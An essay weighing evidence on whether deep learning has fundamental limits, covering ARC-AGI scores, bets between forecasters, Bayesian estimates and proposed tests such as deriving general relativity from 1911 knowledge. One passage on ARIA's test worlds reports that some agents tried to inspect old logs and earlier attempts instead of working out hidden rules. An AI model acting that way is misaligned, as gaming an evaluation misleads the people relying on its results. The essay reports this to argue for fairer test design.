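*A Bear Case*, by the AI researcher Thane Ruthenis, is easier to score because it says what should happen and roughly when. *A Bear Case* predicted that

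- each new GPT model, up to GPT-6, would bring only subtle improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps"
- reinforcement learning would make models reliable in fixed settings, but they would fail badly outside them
- such training wouldn't meaningfully help in areas where answers are hard to check
- reports of models producing innovations by themselves would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked
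- software agents would keep breaking down once a program became complex.

The first prediction looks wrong, since GPT-6 Astra scored about eight times as high as its predecessor on the ARC-AGI-3 games in the same harness. But Ruthenis was writing about gains from larger pre-training runs, and OpenAI hasn't published how much of the improvement came from them. The games also count against the second prediction, because developers had never seen the private games. The fourth was wrong by May 2026, when a model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and the fifth doesn't fit agents that work for days.

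The third prediction has been the most accurate. Models are still much better at tasks where a program can check the answer. They have also improved at other tasks, so "not meaningfully" was too strong. But researchers haven't shown how much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

Ruthenis expected that mathematics would not be "solved", but wrote that if it were, the rest of his predictions might no longer hold. Mathematics isn't solved, since OpenAI's model made no progress on roughly nine-tenths of the problems it tried. But the results go so far beyond what he expected that his condition is met in spirit. Stating the condition beforehand was good practice because it lets readers see which result he would have found most damaging.

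His forecast for the 2030s, that language models will be useful tools and nothing more, isn't due yet.

### The limit that did appear

The grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 give sceptics a better case. Between 2019 and 2024, developers trained language models on far more text with far more computation, and scores rose on most tests but stayed low on these puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the latest base models still did badly on them in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation uses "base" for language models that answer without extra training or extended reasoning on the given puzzle.

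Llama could apply the simple abstract rule ABA to arbitrary new words without writing out any steps, so the foundation's explanation that base models can only memorise patterns and interpolate between them is too strong. A more modest explanation is that a grid puzzle usually requires trying several rules and rejecting most of them, and a network that has to start writing the answer immediately has little room to do this.

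Test-time training got past the barrier in 2024, and reasoning models later went much further. With both methods, the system does substantial work on a puzzle after seeing it. Larger pre-training runs alone had not provided that as of March 2026.

By 2024, base models had a great deal of everyday knowledge and did well on tests such as the Winograd schemas. Larger and larger text predictors did reach a limit, but only after they had acquired much of common sense, at puzzles that most adults can do. This contradicts a possible argument that any such limit would have stopped them before common sense.

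One example can't settle where limits usually lie, but it should lower q, the chance that a limit would block common sense or something easier. Suppose someone starts with no idea what q is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so that the average is one half. After seeing a single limit that lies beyond common sense, the average falls to one third. Someone who began with a 50% chance of a fundamental limitation would then end up at

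0.5 × (1 − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 1/3) = 40%,

compared with 33% if q is one half.

An optimist can reply that the limit did show some signs in models' common sense. When Li and colleagues made models answer the car-wash question immediately, most based their answer on the short distance. A hard enough test of common sense might therefore have revealed the limit earlier. That is plausible, but the tests in use at the time didn't reveal it, and the original argument relies on limits being visible.

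### Whether reasoning models were a new idea

Whether this limitation was fundamental depends on whether we classify reasoning models, which removed it, as an ordinary improvement to deep learning or as a new idea. If they were a new idea, deep learning as people knew it did not overcome the limit.

There is a good case for calling reasoning models ordinary deep learning. A reasoning model is a transformer pre-trained on text, and gradient descent still adjusts its weights. Reinforcement learning wasn't new to deep learning either. Marcus's 2018 paper uses DeepMind's Atari player, which learned by reinforcement, as an example of deep learning's weaknesses, so it would be inconsistent to stop counting the method as deep learning when it succeeds. Chain of thought also began as a way of prompting existing models.

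But nobody got these results just by making the text predictors bigger. *ARC-AGI-3* calls reasoning when a question is asked the "key innovation" and describes it as a second kind of scaling. Anyone who predicted in 2020 that larger versions of GPT-3 would be enough was wrong about the grid puzzles. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now is that...*, argued that pure scaling had failed to produce human-level AI after about half a trillion dollars of investment. The record supports him if "pure scaling" means larger pre-training runs.

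AI Impacts ran into the same difficulty in its list of sceptical arguments. It took "current methods" to mean known techniques with no "qualitatively new ideas", and acknowledged that this wasn't a precise definition. In 2019 researchers knew about transformers, language models and reinforcement learning, but hadn't yet combined them into a model trained to reason in writing. Whether that combination is qualitatively new is partly a matter of taste.

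Premise 3, that further progress will come from the same kind of method, is therefore true or false depending on what counts as the same kind:

| Meaning of "the same kind of method" | Do reasoning models belong to it? | Premise 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models that predict text | No | Already false for abstract reasoning |
| Known techniques from 2019, with no qualitatively new idea | Debatable | Debatable |
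| Any training of many-layered networks to reduce error or raise a reward | Yes | True so far |

The broadest meaning fits the usual definition of deep learning and is the most sensible one for the argument, but it makes the conclusion less useful for forecasting. "Deep learning has no fundamental limitation" then means only that *some* way of training layered networks will reach human-level ability, and that might be a way nobody has thought of yet, which could take a long time to find. People who use the broad meaning to defend premise 3 can't then switch to the narrow one to conclude that current models only need more computation.

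### How long a new paradigm might take

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks this matters less than sceptics suppose. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, he says that even if language models can't reach human-level AI and a new paradigm is necessary, that doesn't mean human-level AI is far off.

Alexander begins by listing the main steps towards today's models, from the neural networks of the 1950s through modern deep learning in about 2010 and the transformer in 2017 to chain of thought in 2024. A sceptic has to say at which step the field went wrong. According to Alexander, LeCun would say it went wrong at language models, since Yann LeCun's alternative is still deep learning. Alexander thinks Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else.

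He then estimates the wait with *Lindy's Law*, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, if a years have passed since the last comparable discovery, the chance of waiting more than t further years is

a ÷ (a + t).

The chance of no such discovery within t years is one half when t = a and three quarters when t = a/3. For a discovery as important as the transformer, a is nine, so there is a 50% chance of one within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For one as important as deep learning, a is 16, so there is a 50% chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. He points out that the chance reaches 25% at about the time when people who believe in language models expect human-level AI anyway.

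The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 3a years, which is 27 years for another transformer and 48 for another deep learning revolution. The calculation is therefore an equally good reply to anyone who is sure that a new paradigm is far away or sure that one is close. The answer also depends on which discoveries count. If chain of thought was a new paradigm, a is only two, and the next one is probably due in about two years.

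Alexander has other reasons to expect a shorter wait. The field has many more researchers than before, and AI systems can increasingly help them. Much of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, whereas a new method could use today's data centres immediately. He also thinks laboratories have little reason to pursue new paradigms while scaling works. If scaling stopped working, he expects there would be a few months of confusion before one of the many existing proposals succeeded and progress resumed at the old rate.

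The grid puzzles are a partial counterexample, because base models were stuck on them for about five years before reasoning models appeared. Alexander could answer, probably rightly, that the big laboratories weren't trying very hard to solve them, since their models were improving at nearly everything else. But a limit on continual learning could be similar. It could slow progress in long jobs while scores on ordinary tests kept rising, so that no laboratory felt forced to look for something new.

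A new method also might not easily replace existing ones. A system that learns continuously might need a different design from the start, and even companies that already owned the computers would have to work out how to train it at scale.

Marcus answered "Probably so" to the title question of *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, part of an earlier exchange with Alexander. That answer is compatible with Alexander's argument about timing, as is *A Bear Case*, which predicted that the missing insights would be few and would take perhaps five to 15 years. But none of this supports the original argument about limits. If a new paradigm arrives soon, human-level AI may come soon too, but the common sense of today's language models will have contributed little to it.

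### Inferring the next success from the last ones

In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise the inference from the record that people who doubt deep learning are always wrong. They point out that neural network researchers spent decades hearing that their method couldn't work, although most of the core techniques existed by 1986 and mainly lacked data and computing power. Having proved those doubters wrong, the researchers tend to dismiss new doubts, even doubts of a very different kind.

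Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is predicting people's futures, such as who will commit a crime or do well in a job. Elaborate models have had trouble beating simple statistical formulas at this. They argue that such problems differ radically from recognising images, so success at one is weak evidence about the other. They are right about the difference, but the example doesn't show a fundamental limitation in the relevant sense, since people can't predict these things well either, probably because much of the outcome depends on later events.

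Some of their other judgements look worse in hindsight. They said the idea that human-level AI was near had "lost touch with reality", and they described language tasks as narrow, with clear right answers. But their objection to the inference is still sound, and the record provides further reasons for it.

The easiest barriers fall first, so the abilities still missing from Cremer's list tend to be the harder ones, and they have remained missing through six years of heavy investment. The barriers that fell also did not fall independently. Training on huge amounts of text dealt with grammar, much of common sense and many other items at once, and reinforcement learning then accounted for much of the rest.

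This greatly affects how much the successes prove. A rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of another success after n successes in n attempts as (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If ten barriers fell for ten unrelated reasons, the chance that the next will fall is about 92%. If two discoveries removed all ten, they count as only two successes, and the chance is 75%. Neither number is very reliable, but ten fallen barriers can be much weaker evidence than they seem.

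The record is better evidence about the forecasters than about the limits. Marcus, Chollet and Ruthenis all gave plausible reasons why deep learning couldn't do certain things that it then did. More recently, in April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* described machines that adapt very efficiently and produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" as still well out of reach. Six months later, a model built the code that Dana Moshkovitz called "completely new". A plausible reason why deep learning can't do something should therefore count for less now than it would have in 2018. It should still count for something, because deep learning can have limits even if people have been bad at predicting them.

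### Moving the barrier or the method

Both camps can also protect their views by changing definitions afterwards. Sceptics can name a new barrier whenever an old one falls, and optimists can call every successful system deep learning, whatever else it contains. If a system that combines a neural network with a proof checker, a search program and hand-written rules counts as deep learning, almost nothing could show that deep learning has a limit.

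*A Bear Case* leaves a similar loophole on the sceptical side. It predicts that a different approach will reach human-level AI and language models won't, but allows that this approach might be "a slight tweak" to their design. Because such a small change could count as a different approach, the prediction could survive almost any success.

The hardest current case is the use of tools and harnesses. Marcus has long favoured *neurosymbolic* systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, argues for them and against the idea that scaling is enough. In May 2026 Marcus (2026) wrote on social media that the laboratories' use of harnesses and symbolic tools was "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years. LeCun had taken the opposing view that neurosymbolic approaches are "incompatible" with the way neural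 networks learn, according to Scientific American. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had told Nature that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake".

Marcus has a point, because he argued in 2018 that deep learning would need other techniques alongside it, and today's coding agents constantly run ordinary programs, which are symbolic. But coding agents differ from the systems he had in mind, in which people design much of the symbolic part. A coding agent mostly writes its own programs, so the network has learned to produce the symbols.

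GPT-5.6 Sol did very well on the public ARC-AGI-3 games only when the Schema harness gave it a method for working out the rules. Marcus expected networks to need this kind of help, so the result counts in his favour. But Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, had a nearly perfect score on the private games with a harness that only managed its memory, which suggests that the next network could do without the help.

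## What evidence would settle the question

Both camps could cite GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on ARC-AGI-3 because nobody had agreed beforehand which harness would count. A result can decide between two views only if their supporters commit to different predictions before they know the result. Otherwise each side can claim afterwards that it expected the result.

By Bayes' rule, a test result supports one view over the other to the extent that it is more likely under that view. If a model has a 90% chance of passing a test whether or not deep learning has a fundamental limitation, a pass shouldn't change anyone's mind, however hard the test looks.

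### Why passes and failures often persuade nobody

When the best score on the private ARC-AGI-3 games was still 7.8%, a reader of The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, commented that a score of 100% would "still be irrelevant". The reader expected developers to reach it by training models on large collections of similar games, and argued that intelligence means coping with completely new situations. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September. The reader deserves credit for objecting before that result. But anyone who holds this view can't treat ARC-AGI-3 as a test of deep learning's limits, because they believe a model with no real intelligence could pass it.

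When GPT-5.6 Sol failed, OpenAI's researchers looked for a fault in the test and largely found one in the harness. Sol completed all six levels of one game once it could keep its earlier reasoning, though no leading model had got past the first level before.

Both objections were reasonable, which makes the habit of questioning only unwelcome results hard to break. Optimists who look for faults only in the tests that models fail will overrate the models, and sceptics who suspect contamination only when models pass will underrate them.

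One remedy is for each side to address its objections before the test. The optimists could choose the harness, and the sceptics could write the test items after the developer has fixed the model's weights. Carla Zoe Cremer proposed something similar after interviewing experts about deep learning's limitations. Pessimists would set tasks whose solution would make them more optimistic, and optimists would try to solve them with deep learning. The ARC-AGI series comes fairly close, with Chollet setting the tasks. But Cremer's proposal also requires the pessimists to say how much a success would change their minds, and saying "this won't prove general intelligence" doesn't specify how much.

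### Conditions for a fair test

The test items have to be new to the model, which can be hard to arrange. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, tests AI agents in artificial worlds where they must discover hidden rules. In early runs, some agents that could see old logs or shared folders tried to inspect previous attempts instead of working out the rules from fresh experiments. Testers therefore have to keep answers off the computer the agent uses, as well as out of the training data.

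Repeated runs matter too, as does how testers combine them. On one of its benchmarks, ARIA runs each model three times in every world and reports the best run. If a model has a one-in-three chance of solving a world on each independent try, its chance of solving it within three tries is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. The best of three is a sensible measure of whether a model can *ever* do something, which is close to the question of whether it has a fundamental limitation, but it is a poor measure of reliability. For another benchmark, ARIA makes 50 attempts with each setup, which also shows how much the results vary.

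People and models should take the test with the same information, tools, time and number of attempts. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run programs during the games, it warned that the human testers had no such tools, not even a scratch pad. Those runs therefore don't compare Astra with people on equal terms.

The testers should also describe the harness and use the same one for every model they compare. If they expect a dispute over what the harness contributed, they can run the same model with a second harness that supplies only memory.

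### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

The best-known proposal is from DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who suggested training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying, "If that is possible, that would be AGI," meaning human-level general intelligence.

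General relativity explains gravity as the curving of space and time by mass and energy. The theory makes a good target because part of the answer is easy to check. Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory can explain, by about 43 arcseconds (a little over a hundredth of a degree) per century. Astronomers knew this well before 1911, and general relativity gives the right number. Other physicists were working on new theories of gravity at the time, and one of them, Gunnar Nordström, published a consistent theory that got Mercury's orbit wrong. The testers would have to decide beforehand whether a theory like Nordström's counts as a pass, a partial success or a failure.

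Sceptics predict that generative AI would fail such a test. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), who also works at DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of inference: finding patterns in data, deducing consequences from axioms, and inventing a new explanation. He thinks generative AI has mastered the first and is rapidly mastering the second, but has no mechanism for the third. His main example is general relativity, because Einstein had so few observations to work from. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes a similar objection, that Einstein had to abandon the existing framework to develop special relativity in 1905, whereas language models can only recombine what they have read.

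The difference between abandoning and recombining isn't so clear in this case. Hendrik Lorentz already had many of the equations of special relativity. Einstein kept them but changed what they meant, and he discarded the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light.

Researchers could instead test an existing model by disguising the physics, but the model might still recognise it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a 20-billion-weight open model had to identify which of two rival accounts was a reinterpretation, for three historical episodes and two invented ones. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names in place, but only 48%, about what guessing would give, when the names were replaced. It had apparently relied on knowing the history. Even in disguise, though, it chose correctly between Einstein and Lorentz every time, because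 the formula (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. The model was small, so the result doesn't show how well the leading ones would judge disguised theories. But if the algebra alone is enough to identify relativity, a fair test needs a model that was never trained on it.

### Models trained on old text

Researchers have begun to build such models. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. This cutoff is too late for Hassabis's test, but the method is the same. They showed the model some programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved a few, and every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the examples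 included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, whose training text ends two years after Hassabis's 1911 cutoff. It does about as well on a set of school science questions as the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions Machina Mirabilis, a recent project that attempted the 1911 test. Nobody appears to have reported a historical model that reached general relativity.

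These failures are almost no evidence for a limit, because a model at the level of GPT-2 would be hopeless at theoretical physics whatever it had read. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text. The old text is also full of scanning errors. A model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

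If a historical model fails in the next year or two, optimists can fairly blame the shortage of text. Sceptics can reply that Einstein read far less than a trillion words. That is a good reply, but it concerns how much data networks need, which is easier to test in other ways than by recreating the physics of 1911.

If a model passed, sceptics would reasonably suspect a leak. Documents can carry the wrong date, and old books often have modern introductions. An early version of talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Talkie's conversational training also relied partly on Claude to grade its replies. A physics model trained with modern help could pick up a hint about curved spacetime in the same way.

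### How far the 1911 test should move a reader

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that deep learning has a fundamental limitation. The test will run for five years with the best historical models anyone can build. If there is no limitation, they think those models have a 30% chance of success, since the text may be too scarce even for a method that works. If there is one, they put the chance at 3% rather than zero, because the limitation might not affect theoretical physics. These numbers are illustrative.

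After a success, the chance of a limitation would be

0.5 × 0.03 ÷ (0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 9%.

After a failure, it would be

0.5 × 0.97 ÷ (0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 58%.

A success would therefore change our beliefs a lot. But failure is much more likely, at 83.5%, and would change them only slightly, so anyone who runs this test should expect to learn little from it.

If there is also a 10% chance that a leak gives the answer away and lets even a limited model succeed, the chance of success rises to about 13% with a limitation and 37% without one. After a success, the chance of a limitation would then be 26%, nearly three times as high as without the leak risk, while a failure would still leave it at 58%. For this test, keeping leaks out of the data could therefore matter more than using a more capable model.

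### ARC-AGI-4

The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it is meant to test the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. ARC Prize wrote in September that it was also considering how to test AI systems for open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

Invention is hard to score. If the test's designers already know a solution, the idea is new only to the model. If they don't, someone has to judge whether the model's idea is any good, and judges may disagree. One compromise is a task with a measurable goal but no known best method, such as writing a shorter program for some job than anyone has written before.

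A high score on ARC-AGI-4 on its first day would be strong evidence that models can already do what it tests, because developers would have had no chance to practise. A low score at first would be weak evidence, since ARC-AGI-3 also began with low scores and lasted less than six months. Sceptics who think invention is the real barrier should predict that ARC-AGI-4 will last much longer than ARC-AGI-3, and give a date. If scores were still low at the end of 2029, after the laboratories had worked hard on the test, that would count against the optimists.

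### Learning a new field as quickly as a person

ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a player learns a small game. A longer version could use an invented legal code, with 200 pages of rules and a set of decided cases. Law students and models would study the same pages, see the cases a few at a time, and predict how the court would rule on new ones. Researchers could then compare how many cases each group needed to reach, say, 90% accuracy.

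A model's earlier training would still give it an advantage, since it has read far more real law than the students have. If it needed no more cases than they did, it could learn at least one new field efficiently, although its original training would remain very inefficient. If it needed ten times as many despite this advantage, that would be good evidence of a limit on how efficiently models learn from data, especially if newer models didn't narrow the gap.

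ARIA's worlds are an early version of this kind of test for science. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also recommends worlds with hidden laws. These worlds are useful because, if AI systems discover simple theories in them but can't find any in real physics, the failure may be partly due to the physics. The remaining laws might be too complicated, or too hard to test, for anyone to find.

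### Getting better at one job

A test of continual learning would have to last for months. A company could start a model and several new employees in the same job on the same day, then measure their mistakes on comparable tasks each month for half a year. At the end, it would give those tasks to a fresh copy of the model that had only the handover notes a new employee would get. If the experienced copy did no better than the fresh one, it would have learned very little in that half year.

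The developer should be free to update the model's weights using what happens on the job, because the question is what deep learning can do, not what today's products do. But the developer shouldn't swap in a better model partway through. In Epoch AI's test on its own work, the best average rose because newer models took part, not because any model had learned the work.

Nobody appears to have published such a test. It could be more useful than the 1911 test because both outcomes are plausible. Suppose there is an 80% chance that models would improve about as much as people if deep learning has no fundamental limitation, and a 30% chance if it has one. If the initial probability of a limitation is 50%, a success would lower it to 27% and a failure would raise it to 78%. The test would have to use a fairly ambitious job, though, since a model can learn a simple one from a page of notes.

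### A curve that goes flat

The strongest evidence for a limit would be if models stopped improving even as developers kept adding computation and trying new training methods. So far, their scores have kept rising, quickly in mathematics and on unfamiliar games, and more slowly on freelance work.

A flat curve can be misleading, however, because scores also stop rising when models are already near the maximum or when investors stop paying for bigger data centres. Better evidence would come from several tests with plenty of room for improvement, with scores plotted against the computation used instead of the date. A plateau on one kind of task isn't enough either, since a new method can end it, as reasoning models did on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. But if computation grew tenfold and the main laboratories tried several new methods, with hardly any progress on invention, long tasks or learning from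 few examples, that would be strong evidence against the optimists.

Continued improvement can't show that deep learning has no limit, because one could always appear later. But the possible limits would matter less as models took over more of what people do.

### Public bets

Both sides of a bet have to write down their terms. In 2022, Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that by June 2025 an image generator would be able to combine the parts of a scene correctly. The bet used five prompts, including one for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, one of ten images got every detail right. He declared victory within months, then withdrew the claim after readers objected to his judging. In 2025 he claimed the win again with a newer model that produced much better pictures.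 The optimists won Timothy Gowers's bet on mathematics more quickly.

The bet most relevant to deep learning's limits is still open. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he is more than about 91% confident that AI will succeed.

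The ten tasks include learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. Models seem to be making good progress on both, although the ARC-AGI-3 games are much simpler than most commercial ones. But three of the tasks require Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. If the judges reject all three, Marcus wins even if models do the other seven perfectly. The result could therefore depend on literary taste, in which case it would be weak evidence about whether deep learning has a limit.

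### Disagreements about the word "reasoning"

Some disagreements would remain after all of these tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a rule about its last digit. Two people can agree that it works this way, and agree on which other sums it will get right, yet disagree about whether to call it reasoning. More experiments won't settle their disagreement, because they already expect the same results.

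We can find out whether a disagreement about reasoning is factual by banning the word and asking both people what they expect to happen. Someone who says that models don't really reason may mean that they will fail on long sums unless they write out the steps, or that they will never learn a job the way a new employee does. Tests can show that either claim is wrong. If the person expects no difference in what models can do, the claim might be about consciousness, or about which processes deserve to be called reasoning.

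No situation is completely new, even to a person, though the reader of The Algorithmic Bridge took handling "completely new situations" as the mark of intelligence. Einstein had Lorentz's equations, and the people who tested the ARC-AGI-3 games had seen objects fall and bounce. How new a situation must be to test intelligence is partly a choice of definition, but researchers can measure how well a model copes as situations get less familiar.
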